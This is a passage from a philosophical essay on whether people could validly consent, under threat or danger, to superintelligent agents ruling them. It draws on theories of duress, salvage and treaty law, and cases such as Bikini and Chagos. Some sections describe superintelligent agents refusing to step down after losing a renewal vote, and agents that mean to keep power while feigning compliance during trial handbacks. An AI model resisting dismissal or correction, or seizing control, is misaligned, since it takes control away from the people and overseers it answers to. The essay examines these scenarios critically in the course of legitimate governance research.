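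The yearly week of human control would add little risk. Suppose the danger is constant, the restricted powers are enough to reduce it, and the protection works only while the proposers are in charge. Twenty such weeks over 20 years would then raise the total risk from 3% to about 3.6%, while dismissing the proposers after ten years would raise it to about 18%. People might reasonably decide never to withdraw, and it would be hard to tell whether they approved of the proposers or were merely afraid to lose them. If the danger can be reduced only by controlling births, the second term would also have to change, and people would give up more at each renewal.

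### If the proposers could ignore a withdrawal

Proposers who stayed on after losing a renewal vote would no longer have permission to govern, and people would be entitled to resist them. In the same way, a houseguest who is too strong to throw out becomes a trespasser once the owner tells him to leave. Losing permission could matter a great deal to agents who cared about acting permissibly. But it would not satisfy Pettit, because the population would still be relying on the proposers' good character.

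Rost considers four reasons a system might accept correction. It might sincerely value accepting correction, but making sure of that is a large part of the unsolved problem of alignment. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this in a system this capable. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the superior agent that people had wanted. Finally, it might conclude that keeping human trust helps it govern well. Rost leaves this last possibility open. In that case, the population would be safe for as long as the proposers remained convinced by this reasoning.

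The yearly week of human control would provide some evidence of how the proposers would respond to being dismissed. If they made excuses in the third year, the population would have a warning while it still had working power stations. Nineteen smooth handbacks would be weaker evidence, because proposers who intended to keep power would also give it up for a week. Only a real dismissal would show what they do when they stand to lose power permanently. A right to withdraw is therefore worth most when people can enforce it themselves, which depends on how far the proposers' abilities exceed theirs.

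### Opposition inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026, several leaders of AI companies rejected handing society over to AI. On October 22, Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus." As Ball describes it, this is the view that competition will end human control of the economy and increasingly of politics, much as in the accounts of gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay Ball adapted from the lecture, appeared within about a month, with a note that the views are his own.

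In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry expect AI to sideline humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If it is inevitable, asking for the public's consent would be a formality. Ball argued that they have overestimated the speed of the change, since unemployment is lower than they would once have predicted for AI as capable as today's. But he acknowledged that he could be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

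Part of Ball's case for human control, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, is that humans are entitled to stay in charge because they built civilization. The article criticizes him for not explaining why human control is valuable. Donahue offers one possible explanation, that control lets peoples achieve something of moral worth. Neither argument shows that people cannot give their control away.

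Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote in late November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He was implicitly reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who had reported finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Wang called for technology that gives all humans more agency, and said this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path." The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian replied, in a comment quoted by Common Dreams, that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should require it to.

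Commercial rivalry may also have influenced these statements. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. The company replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called handing government to AI "a terrible idea," though he favors letting AI systems do more tasks on their own, such as driving cars and designing drugs.

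OpenAI proposed a more direct remedy on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. This would address the gap in ability, which Rost identifies as the cause of domination, but a population that already faces the proposers has lost the chance to set such a limit. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

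Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any of the companies has a stable alternative to handover. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as handover is not building superintelligence. He also quotes Amodei's principle that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." The principle is easy to accept when the gain is a faster planning system, but in the worked case security means the lives of ten million people, and anyone who says "never" has to ask parents to leave their children with a 30% chance of dying. Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, but he does not say what should happen if those processes produce a vote for handover. Handover would be a terrible idea, which is a good reason to vote against it, but a vote for it could still be valid.

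## Does a threat cancel consent, and does it matter who makes it?

Even if a people is entitled to give power away, it has to do so freely. In the worked case, anyone who refuses the plan faces a 30% chance of dying. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether a promise made out of fear can be binding. More recently they have asked whether it matters who caused the fear.

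### Hobbes and Locke on forced promises

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that such promises do bind. His reasoning, which runs through several chapters, is roughly this:

1. People who act out of fear still act voluntarily. A merchant who throws his goods overboard to keep his ship afloat does so willingly, since he could have kept them and risked drowning.
2. A promise binds when the person who makes it gets something in return. A prisoner who promises a ransom gets his life.
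3. Where no government exists to enforce rules, nothing is unjust, so the captor did no wrong by threatening him.
4. The prisoner must therefore pay, unless the law of some government releases him.

Hobbes used this argument to explain how conquest could found a government. In his view, a conqueror's right to rule comes from the promise of obedience that the defeated make to save their lives, not from victory itself. A captive in chains has made no such promise and may escape or even kill his captor. He thought the governments people set up for themselves were similar, because people create them out of fear of one another, so if fear canceled promises, nobody would have to obey any government.

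By this reasoning, the population's yes would count in all four versions, even version 2, where the proposers make the threat. Hobbes might still worry about the plan, because he warned that whoever performs first in a bargain has no assurance that the other side will follow unless some power can compel it. The population would hand over control on day 90, but the proposers would need 20 years to deliver the promised safety, and nobody could compel them to.

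Locke took the opposite view of forced promises in the *Second Treatise*. If a robber breaks into a man's house and makes him sign over his estate with a dagger at his throat, the robber gains no title to it. Locke thought that a conqueror in an unjust war was a robber on a larger scale. His argument has four premises:

1. People have rights against one another before any government exists.
2. Someone who attacks them without just cause violates those rights.
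3. Taking a thing by force does not transfer the right to it. If a thief takes my horse, the horse is still mine and he must give it back.
4. A promise that someone extorts by force is no different from the horse.

So in version 2, even a unanimous yes would give the proposers nothing. Locke added that a conqueror who fights a *just* war gains power only over those who took part in the violence against him, not over their children.

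Hobbes and Locke disagree about whether strangers with no common government can wrong each other. If they can't, then superintelligent agents who threaten a population do it no injustice, and Hobbes is right that their threat is just one more danger. But Locke holds that wrongful force, not fear itself, cancels a promise, which explains, as Hobbes's view doesn't, why it matters who makes the threat. People who found a state out of fear of thieves are making an agreement with neighbors who have not threatened them, so their fear doesn't cancel it.

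### When a proposal is a threat

Modern philosophers have tried to define when a proposal amounts to wrongful force. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, a robber and a drug company could both say "Your money or your life." Robert Nozick suggested in 1969 that we can tell such proposals apart by comparing them with a baseline, which is how things would normally go for the person if nobody made the proposal. A threat makes refusing worse than the baseline, and an offer does not. The robber is making a threat because someone who refuses him dies when she would otherwise have lived, whereas someone who refuses the drug company is as ill as she was before.

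Nozick saw that "normally" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does him a favor. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the slave at all. When the two baselines give different results, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer, so the slave faces a threat.

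In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline throughout. In his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than she is entitled to be. The threat is coercive if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

In version 2, refusing the plan exposes the population to a danger that it would not otherwise have faced and that nobody had a right to create, so the proposal is a threat by both baselines. In version 1, it is an offer by both, because the danger is natural and the proposers can help only through the plan. The baselines can give different results in version 4, where the proposers could remove a natural danger with trivial effort. Refusing leaves the population no worse off than if the proposers had never arrived, but worse off than it ought to be if it is entitled to their help.

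Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, object to the requirement that the victim have no reasonable choice but to give in. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part to fulfill a contract. Its supplier has the part but demands five times the usual price. Paying and refusing would do about equal damage, so refusing would be reasonable, but the supplier is still coercing the manufacturer. Kiener and Patterson borrow a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg between coercive *pressure*, the difference between the damage from giving in and the damage from refusing, and coercive *burden*, their sum. If giving in does 90 units of damage and refusing does 95, the pressure is only 5 but the burden is 185. A citizen in version 2 who thinks permanent subjection almost as bad as the danger could face a similar choice. The fact that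 she could also reasonably have refused would not make her consent any more valid.

Danger alone does not cancel consent. Wertheimer observed that people hope never to have cancer, but those who have it want to be able to authorize surgery. If the illness canceled a patient's consent, her surgeon would have to operate without permission or let her die. Likewise, if a natural danger canceled the consent of everyone it threatened, the population in version 1 could not authorize anyone to help it. This is a good argument for letting frightened people make agreements that get them out of danger, but a weaker one for agreements that last long after the danger has passed.

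### When someone else makes the threat

In version 3, a third party threatens the population, and the proposers offer to protect it on the plan's terms. Since about 2013, philosophers have developed at least six theories of how a third party's threat affects consent.

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that a threat can cancel consent no matter who makes it, but only if it is strong enough to control the victim's decision and the person making it has no right to do so. In one case, a thug tells a woman that he will beat her up unless she gives a bystander $500. The bystander innocently accepts the money and still has it when she escapes and asks for it back. He should return it, and Millum concludes that her consent was never valid, because the thug had in effect made her decision for her.

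Millum thinks bystanders may sometimes act on such consent. Suppose the thug will beat the woman unless she gets a tattoo, and she asks a tattoo artist who has no other way to protect her. The artist may go ahead if the two of them would reasonably decide on this together, each taking the other's interests as seriously as their own. In version 3, the proposers could therefore use whatever powers a fair negotiation would have given them. The $500 case suggests that they should also give those powers back if the third party goes away.

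Dougherty starts from a pair of cases about a struggling nightclub. One customer gets into the VIP area by threatening to take his business elsewhere, which would cost the owner $1,000. Another gets in by threatening to spread false rumors that would cost the same. The owner is under equal pressure in both cases, but only the threat of rumors cancels her consent. Dougherty's Complaint Principle explains why. Consent is normally invalid when three things are true:

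1. The person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing.
2. She has a legitimate complaint against that person for doing so.
3. Her complaint is about how the penalty changes her reasons for refusing.

The penalty can fall on other people. An 85-year-old who votes for the plan in version 2 only to save her grandchildren is under duress, although she may not expect to live another 20 years. The person who imposes the penalty doesn't need a hostile motive either. Dougherty imagines an angry man who knows he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and who warns her out of concern. Her consent is still invalid. The same would be true if the proposers sincerely warned that they would be unable to stop themselves from doing harm unless put in charge.

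Dougherty's Authorization Principle makes an exception for some third-party threats. If a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, she can validly ask the bystander to smash the teapot, because that is what she wants him to do in a situation that he can't change. But if the bully will smash her glasses unless she *asks* a stranger to pinch her, her glasses are safe once she has asked. She doesn't want the pinch, so the stranger isn't permitted to pinch her. The population in version 3 could therefore authorize the proposers to rule if their rule is what keeps it safe. If the third party would stand down as soon as the vote passed, whatever happened next, the vote would not authorize the proposers to rule.

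Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, holds that whether coercion invalidates consent depends on the conduct of the person who receives the consent. Kiener argues that Millum's reasonable joint decision has all the essential features of valid consent, so there is no good reason to call the consent invalid. On this view, coercion cancels consent that the recipient has "obtained by" it, but not consent that it has "merely motivated." Recipients obtain consent by coercion if they make the threat or collaborate in it, exploit it, or withhold an easy way out. Suppose a thug threatens a woman to make her get a tattoo. An artist who charges her five times the normal price exploits the threat, so her consent to the tattoo is valid but her consent to the price is not. If another artist could stop the thug with a phone call, because the thug is his biggest fan, but refuses to make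 it, even her consent to the tattoo is invalid.

Under Kiener's theory, the population's consent can be partly valid. If the proposers need to control energy to hold off the third party, but also ask for control over births because frightened people will agree to it, the consent is valid for energy but not for births.

Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, proposes a test for consent given under a third party's threat. The victim's consent is valid if she can choose among all the options the recipient has a duty to offer, and he has not added any autonomy-reducing option he has a duty not to offer. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, raise a difficulty. Suppose someone will kill a woman unless she consents to sex with another man, who assures her that he will not act on her consent. He has offered her everything he should, so her consent seems to pass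 the test, yet he plainly has no permission to have sex with her. Gerver agrees, but Bajaj and Tomlin doubt that the test can explain why he has no permission.

Enoch argues that people always consent to one thing *rather than* another. A man who pays off a thug has consented to paying rather than being beaten, but not to paying rather than being left alone with his money. The second comparison is the one that counts between him and the thug, because the thug owed it to him to leave him alone. If the same threat leads him to pay a bodyguard, the comparison that counts is between paying and going unprotected, because the bodyguard does not owe him free protection. This explains how a threat can cancel consent given to one person but not to another, which Enoch thinks Kiener's theory leaves unexplained.

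Enoch adds that a bystander who knows about the threat should hold the money only until the danger is over, if doing so is no burden. Proposers who could protect the population just as well under a temporary arrangement would have a similar duty to ask only for that.

Bajaj and Tomlin argue that consent can be partly valid, and that consent under severe coercion is at most partly valid. It weakens the recipient's duties without removing them, so the recipient also needs a strong independent reason to act. If a killer threatens to kill a woman unless she has sex with another man, and she agrees, the man may go ahead because it will save her life. But he still wrongs her, and Bajaj and Tomlin think it would be insulting to call the sex fully consensual. If saying yes is enough to save her, he has no such reason and must not touch her.

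In version 3, the proposers would therefore need a strong reason for each power they used, and they would wrong people to some degree even when they used it permissibly. They would lose that reason once the third party had gone. One objection is that this view prevents the population from releasing its rescuers from any wrongdoing, even though it might sincerely want to. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that their account gives victims the different option of permitting an act while insisting that it wrongs them.

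### Verdicts on the four versions

None of these writers discusses anything like the plan, so the verdicts below come from applying their principles to it. The verdicts concern only duress, so consent that a threat does not cancel may still be invalid for other reasons, such as manipulation.

| Theory | 1. Natural danger, help only through the plan | 2. Proposers make the threat | 3. Third party makes the threat | 4. Natural danger, easy rescue withheld |
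|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Locke | Binding | Void | Binding | Void |
| Wertheimer | Valid | Void | Valid | Void if the proposers owe rescue |
| Millum | Valid | Void | Void, but the proposers may act on a reasonable joint decision | Void if the proposers owe rescue |
| Dougherty | Valid | Void | Valid if people sincerely want the proposers to rule, given the threat | Void if the proposers owe rescue |
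| Kiener | Valid | Void | Valid, except for terms that exploit the threat | Void if the proposers owe rescue |
| Gerver | Valid | Void | Valid if the proposers offer every option they should | Void if the proposers owe rescue |
| Enoch | Valid | Void | Valid if the proposers do not owe protection on better terms | Void if the proposers owe rescue |
| Bajaj and Tomlin | Valid | Void | Partly valid | Void if the proposers owe rescue |

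Only Hobbes thinks that agents can gain a right to rule by threatening people, and his argument relies on the claim that the threat wrongs no one. Few people today would accept that claim, so version 2 is the easiest of the four.

The disagreement about version 3 is smaller than it looks in the table. The proposers could act under all the modern theories if their control really was necessary to protect the population. The theories differ mainly over whether the proposers would wrong people by acting, and whether they would have to give the power back. Version 3 also resembles hiring a bodyguard more than getting the tattoo, because the third party has not demanded that anyone accept the plan. If so, the Complaint Principle does not apply, since nobody has attached a penalty to refusing the plan in particular. Even Millum, and Bajaj and Tomlin, might then treat the consent as fully valid.

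### Do the proposers owe rescue?

In version 4, nearly all the modern theories lead to the question of whether the proposers owe the population their help. If they do, Gerver would say the proposers have failed to offer an option they had a duty to offer. Enoch would say people have accepted the plan over a 30% risk, but not over the free rescue they were entitled to. Millum compares a party who receives consent this way to a rescuer who will not pull a drowning man from the water until the man signs over all his property.

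Locke had already drawn this conclusion in the *First Treatise of Government*. He thought that God requires people with plenty to relieve those in extreme need. A rich man who withholds this relief to make a poor man his vassal is therefore no better than a strong man who holds a dagger to a weak one and offers him death or slavery. For Locke, the proposers in version 4 would have no more right to rule than those in version 2.

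Philosophers disagree about how much a rescuer must sacrifice, and Kiener surveys their views. Peter Singer would require people to help unless they had to give up something of comparable moral importance. Others require only a moderate sacrifice, or, like Scanlon, only a slight one, and the least demanding view requires help only when it involves no real sacrifice. Almost all of these views therefore require help when the sacrifice is trivial. But the duty has limits. Kiener describes an artist who could give a threatened woman a smaller, less painful tattoo only by suffering severe injury himself. He is allowed to offer her only the larger one, and her consent to it is valid.

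A defender of the proposers could argue that they are not refusing a rescue. Rescue usually means helping someone out of immediate peril, like a child drowning in a pond. The population's risk of catastrophe, about 1.8% each year, is closer to the dangers that charities work on, and people may generally choose which charities to support. But the proposers could hardly rely on this argument while giving the population only 90 days to decide, because a danger urgent enough to justify that deadline is also urgent enough to call for rescue. An expected loss of 3 million lives also seems too large to treat as one good cause among many.

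Some libertarians deny that strangers owe one another rescue. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who invents a cure may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because his refusal leaves nobody worse off than if he had never invented it. The proposers are more like the researcher, since their ability to remove the danger is their own. Anyone who accepts Nozick's view of the researcher should conclude that duress does not invalidate the population's yes in version 4.

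I find this hard to accept when the researcher would lose nothing by providing the cure and demands permanent rule over the patients in return. Many people who would let him charge a high price would still think he must not let ten million people die for refusing to obey him forever.

 

The proposers could also argue that human morality does not apply to non-human agents, but they would then lose their claim to power. They want the vote to give them rights over the population, and only an agent to whom morality applies can acquire rights from a promise. Kiener and Patterson revive an idea of the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, that people can make themselves unfit to acquire a right by wronging the person they would acquire it from. Proposers who owed nothing to anyone could not become unfit in this way, because they could do no wrong, but they still could not acquire the right.

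Even a rescuer with a duty to help may set some conditions. A lifeboat crew can tell swimmers to board one at a time, and the proposers could ask the population to shut down its power stations for a day if the rescue required it. They could also ask to be reimbursed, although in version 4 their expenses are trivial. If they had good reason to fear that the population would attack them afterward, the rescue would be risky for them, and they could reasonably ask for guarantees that it wouldn't. It is hard to see how such guarantees could include control over births.

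If the proposers do owe rescue, people may still be wise to vote yes. In another of Wertheimer's examples, which Kiener discusses, a driver whose car would otherwise be stuck for hours agrees to pay an extortionate $200 for a tow. Wertheimer thinks she may have validly permitted the towing without owing the full $200. Similarly, the population could permit the proposers to remove the danger without owing them obedience. Later generations could demand the power back without breaking a binding promise, though they might be unable to enforce the demand.

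### A danger that came with the proposers

Suppose instead that several companies raced to build superintelligent systems, and the race produced both the proposers and a danger, such as a rival system that nobody controls. The proposers have threatened nobody, but the danger would not exist without the effort to build them.

Courts have treated a buyer who finds someone in distress differently from one who caused the distress. Kiener and Patterson contrast two American cases. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), a court declined to undo the sale of a painting whose owners had needed to reach safety, because the defendant had not caused their duress. In *Totem Marine* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court found economic duress where a company withheld payment from a contractor whose desperate finances the company had partly caused. The proposers fall between these cases, since the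 fact that they were created helped cause the danger, but nothing they did caused it.

People can acquire duties from harm they cause innocently. A driver whose brakes fail without warning should do more for the cyclist she hits than a passerby should. Millum suggests that medical researchers may have a duty to help volunteers whose families coerce them into a study, because the researchers' recruiting led to the coercion. If the proposers' existence helped create the danger, they may have a duty to remove it even if that requires a substantial sacrifice. That duty would limit how far they could legitimately bargain for power.

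The proposers might sometimes be able to end the danger by standing aside. If a neighboring state threatened to attack for as long as they were running, and a two-year pause would calm it, then proposers who demanded power instead of pausing would be refusing an easy way to end the danger. If only their permanent destruction would satisfy the neighbor, they could compare themselves to the artist who need not accept severe injury, though that comparison depends on whether destruction would harm them as it would harm a person.

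The proposers might also have gained from the danger without helping to cause it. Enoch mentions a bodyguard who isn't working with the thug but makes little effort to stop him, because threats bring the bodyguard business. Enoch treats this as a borderline case in which consent may be valid only to a degree. Proposers who knew of a cheaper defense but kept quiet because fear made their plan more attractive would be in much the same position. If they were working with the companies that knowingly created the danger, the case would be close to version 2, even if nobody had made a threat.

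Dougherty leaves open whether social conditions can cancel consent when no particular person imposes a penalty, but suggests asking which of those conditions people have to accept. The population has to accept that asteroids exist, but not a race that a few companies could have stopped. Its complaint about the race is against those companies first, and against the proposers only if they took part or owe a remedy. Some members of the population may have run the companies. An engineer who helped to speed up the race has a weaker complaint about the choice she now faces than a farmer who had no part in it, so duress might cancel the farmer's consent but not the engineer's.

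## Agreements made under pressure in law and history

Judges and diplomats have ruled on agreements between desperate people and those with power over them. They let some of these agreements stand with corrected terms and canceled others.

### Rescue at sea

In 1903 an English court heard a dispute over a tug's fee for helping a ship. The *Port Caledonia* and the *Anna* had been sheltering in a harbor when the *Port Caledonia* dragged her anchors and came dangerously close to the other ship. When her master asked a tug for help, the tug's master answered, "£1,000 or no rope." The ship's master agreed to pay, but the judge refused to enforce the bargain and awarded the tug £200.

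*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Cooper, 1996) describes an earlier case with more at stake. In 1875 the *Medina* was wrecked in the Red Sea, stranding 550 pilgrims on a rock six feet above the water. The captain of a passing ship, the *Timor*, demanded £4,000 to take them to Jeddah. He turned down £2,000 and would not let an arbitrator set the price, so the *Medina*'s captain agreed. The Court of Appeal called this "practical compulsion," since no honest captain would leave 550 people in danger of drowning to save money. The *Timor*'s owners received £1,800 instead of the agreed £4,000.

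The danger alone did not cancel either bargain. Lennox-King's *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* discusses an 1891 case in which the judge required both unequal terms between the parties and an exorbitant price before cancelling an agreement. Ships that need rescuing are always on unequal terms with their rescuers, so if inequality alone were enough, no rescuer could rely on an agreed price. The courts also want to encourage future rescues.

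The 1989 Salvage Convention, which Britain enacted through the *Merchant Shipping (Salvage and Pollution) Act 1994*, has a similar rule. Under Article 7, a court may annul or modify a contract if a party agreed to it under undue influence or the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the work done. Lennox-King points out that the rescuer need not have done anything wrong, or even known about the danger.

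Judges can disagree about when a price becomes exorbitant. According to the reports on OpenJurist, the master of the *Tillamook* demanded "$20,000 or nothing" to tow the *Sirius*, when the property at risk was worth $143,539. One American court thought the price high but enforceable, but a later ruling in the same case found it inequitable and cut it to $8,000.

Ordinary contract law gives less protection, because refusing to make a contract is usually lawful. *Contracting Under Lawful Act Duress* (Tamblyn, 2010) discusses a company that owned vehicles a failed business needed. The company was owed £34,000 but demanded £82,000 for the vehicles, and the court let it keep the money. Tamblyn suggests that judges should ask whether someone who threatens a lawful act is honestly pursuing his legitimate interests or trying to injure the other side. The proposers in version 4, who refuse an easy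 rescue except in return for power, might pass that test. They do not want to hurt anyone, so the result would depend on whether ruling ten million people can count as a legitimate interest.

A New Zealand court considered both bodies of law after the container ship *Rena* ran aground in 2011. A salvage company urgently needed a tanker to remove the oil and hired the only suitable one available, under protest, for $200,000 a day. Sullivan (2015), in *Svitzer Salvage v Z Energy Limited and Another [2013] NZHC 2585*, thinks the usual rate probably did not exceed $30,000. The court dismissed the claim of duress under contract law, partly because much of the pressure came from the approaching storm and other sources. It left the claim under Article 7 for a full trial because it feared discouraging future rescuers.

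### Correcting the price in version 4

If a court treated the agents proposing the course like a tug that had rescued a ship, it would let the rescue stand but reduce what the population owed for it. This is close to Kiener's view that consent can be valid for a service but not for an extortionate price.

The convention's rules on saving lives would go further. Article 10 requires a ship's master to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, if he can do so without serious danger to his ship and the people on it. Under Article 16, the people he saves owe him no payment, unless national law provides otherwise. By these rules, the proposers would have to remove the danger, and the ten million people would owe them nothing for their lives. The proposers might still claim some money for saving the power stations.

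A court can reduce a £1,000 towing fee to £200 because a smaller sum of money is still a suitable payment for a tow. Control over births, even in a smaller amount, is much less clearly a suitable payment for anything. A judge could limit the proposers to governing for 20 years instead of forever, but this would still treat power over people as a fee.

The proposers might need some powers to carry out the rescue, and those powers are different from a fee. A tug has to control a ship's course while towing it, but the tug's master does not choose where the ship goes after it reaches port. In version 4, the proposers would need few such powers, and only briefly.

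Maritime practice also offers a way to avoid bargaining in an emergency. Under the "no cure, no pay" principle, which IMO's *International Convention on Salvage* traces to a 1910 treaty, rescuers earn a reward only if they succeed. Most salvors now use a standard contract, Lloyd's Open Form, that lets arbitrators in London set the amount afterward, so a captain can accept help at once without agreeing to a price. The population could offer the proposers similar terms, under which they would remove the danger now and independent arbitrators would later decide what the population owes them. If the proposers refused, as the *Timor*'s captain refused arbitration, it would most likely be because they wanted more than any fair arbitrator would give them.

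### Treaties signed under threat

For centuries, international law generally upheld treaties that a defeated country had signed to end a war. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has two articles on coercion.

Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative. The International Law Commission (1966), the United Nations body that drafted the convention, discussed the 1939 treaty that made Bohemia and Moravia a German protectorate. Hitler had summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, and Hácha signed before dawn after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague.

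Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was procured by threatening or using force against a country in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* records that some members also wanted to cover other pressure, such as a threat "to strangle the economy of a country." The majority limited the article to force. Some governments already feared that states would escape their treaties through unfounded claims of coercion, and the Commission thought a narrow definition would reduce this risk.

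At the conference that adopted the convention, nineteen states, most of them African or Asian, proposed that economic and political pressure should also make a treaty void. Their opponents objected that this would put many treaties in doubt, because richer states nearly always have something that poorer ones need. The nineteen did not press for a vote. The conference instead adopted a declaration that condemned military, political and economic coercion but does not make a treaty void.

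If the proposers and the population were states, version 2 would fall under Article 52, because the proposers threaten to expose the population to a deadly danger. Article 44 does not allow the acceptable parts of a coerced treaty to be saved, so the whole plan would be void, including any sensible limits on energy. The Commission thought it important for such a treaty to be void from the start, even if the victim might later want to keep it. Once free of the threat, the victim could then decide as an equal whether to make a new treaty.

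In version 4, Article 52 would probably not invalidate the plan, since refusing to help is not force. A captain who accepts a tow has more protection from a hard bargain than a country that signs a treaty, perhaps partly because the Admiralty judges could revise a price. No court has a general power to rewrite treaties, so a harsh treaty can only be enforced or canceled.

In version 3, the third party has not demanded that anyone accept the plan, so the agreement would resemble a defensive alliance. Western countries founded NATO in 1949 largely out of fear of the Soviet Union, and that fear did not void their treaty.

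### Bikini Atoll

The powerful have sometimes sought agreement from a whole people rather than through a treaty with its government. On February 10, 1946, Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshall Islands, met the people of Bikini Atoll after church. He asked them to leave temporarily so that the United States could test atomic bombs "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars." The islanders conferred, and their leader, Juda, replied that they would go, believing that everything was in the hands of God. Nine of the eleven family heads chose to move to Rongerik, another atoll. The Navy took all 167 islanders there in March.

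The Navy had announced its choice of Bikini more than two weeks before Wyatt asked the islanders to leave. The United States had just defeated Japan and its military was occupying the atoll, so the islanders had little reason to think they could refuse. They may have had a real choice in picking Rongerik, but only about where to go. Wyatt later had the meeting re-enacted for Navy cameras.

The Bikini islanders did not have enough food on Rongerik, and within two years they were close to starvation. The United States exploded 23 nuclear devices at Bikini between 1946 and 1958. Some families returned in the 1970s after officials declared the atoll safe, but had to leave again in 1978 because they had absorbed dangerous amounts of radioactive cesium from local food. Even if the islanders' agreement in 1946 was valid, it covered only a temporary absence and could not justify what followed.

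The proposers might make a similar request, such as asking a region's people to leave for a few years during a construction project. To avoid a repeat of what happened at Bikini, the people would need a return date in the agreement, their own instruments for measuring any damage, and enough food and land to live on if they could never return.

### The Act of Free Choice in West Papua

The procedure in West Papua was much more elaborate. In the New York Agreement of 1962, the Netherlands agreed with Indonesia to transfer the territory, then a Dutch colony, to the United Nations, which passed it to Indonesia the following year. The agreement required Indonesia to let the inhabitants decide by the end of 1969 whether to remain with it. All adults were to be eligible to take part, "in accordance with international practice."

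Indonesia argued that the terrain and the people's lack of political experience made a general vote impractical, and instead used *musyawarah*, a traditional form of discussion that aims at consensus. Eight regional assemblies, with 1,026 members in all, met between July 14 and August 2, 1969, to decide for about 800,000 people. Every assembly unanimously chose to remain with Indonesia.

The UN secretary-general's representative, Fernando Ortiz-Sanz, had suggested letting each adult in the towns vote and consulting people collectively elsewhere. His staff observed the selection of only 195 of the assemblies' members. He reported that the government had kept tight political control over the population throughout, and concluded that an act of free choice had taken place in accordance with *Indonesian* practice. In November the General Assembly took note of the result by 84 votes to none, with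 30 abstentions. Chakravarthy Narasimhan, a senior UN official at the time, later called the process "just a whitewash."

Unanimity was weak evidence of what Papuans wanted. If just 1% of them had favored independence, and Indonesia had picked the 1,026 members at random and let them vote freely and in secret, the chance of a unanimous result would have been about 1 in 30,000. A defender could reply that *musyawarah* is meant to end in agreement, even when people disagree at first. But if the procedure would have produced unanimity anyway, we can infer very little about Papuans' wishes from the result.

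Ortiz-Sanz's team could observe and advise, but it could not stop Indonesia from choosing the voting method. In a vote on the plan, observers should have the power to cancel the result, and the proposers should have no part in selecting the voters.

### Chagos and consent under colonial rule

Mauritius was a British colony in 1965, when its leaders came to London to negotiate independence. Britain wanted to keep the Chagos Archipelago, which it administered as part of the colony, so that the United States could build a military base there. On September 23 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, met the Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam. An official wrote in a note for the meeting that the object was to "frighten him with hope," meaning hope of independence and fear that he would not get it unless he gave up the islands. Ramgoolam agreed in principle the same day, and the colony's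 Council of Ministers confirmed the agreement in November. Britain paid £3 million in compensation. Mauritius became independent in 1968, and by 1973 Britain had removed the islands' entire population.

In 2017 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The Court gave it on February 25, 2019. Its reasoning about consent went roughly as follows:

1. The people of a colony have a right to self-determination, which covers the colony's territory as a whole.
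2. A colonial power may therefore detach part of the territory only if the people freely and genuinely agree.
3. Mauritius was under Britain's authority when its ministers agreed, so their agreement was not an international agreement between two independent parties.
4. Consent in such a situation calls for "heightened scrutiny."
5. In the circumstances, the detachment did not rest on the free and genuine will of the people.

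By thirteen votes to one, the judges concluded that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

The Court did not require proof that anyone had threatened Ramgoolam with violence. Britain had tied independence to the loss of the islands, although by the Court's reasoning it already owed Mauritius the whole territory. The case resembles version 4 if the proposers owe the population a rescue and offer it only in exchange for power. The Chagos opinion is a better precedent for that version than Article 52, because the Court considered the relationship between the parties as well as the use of force.

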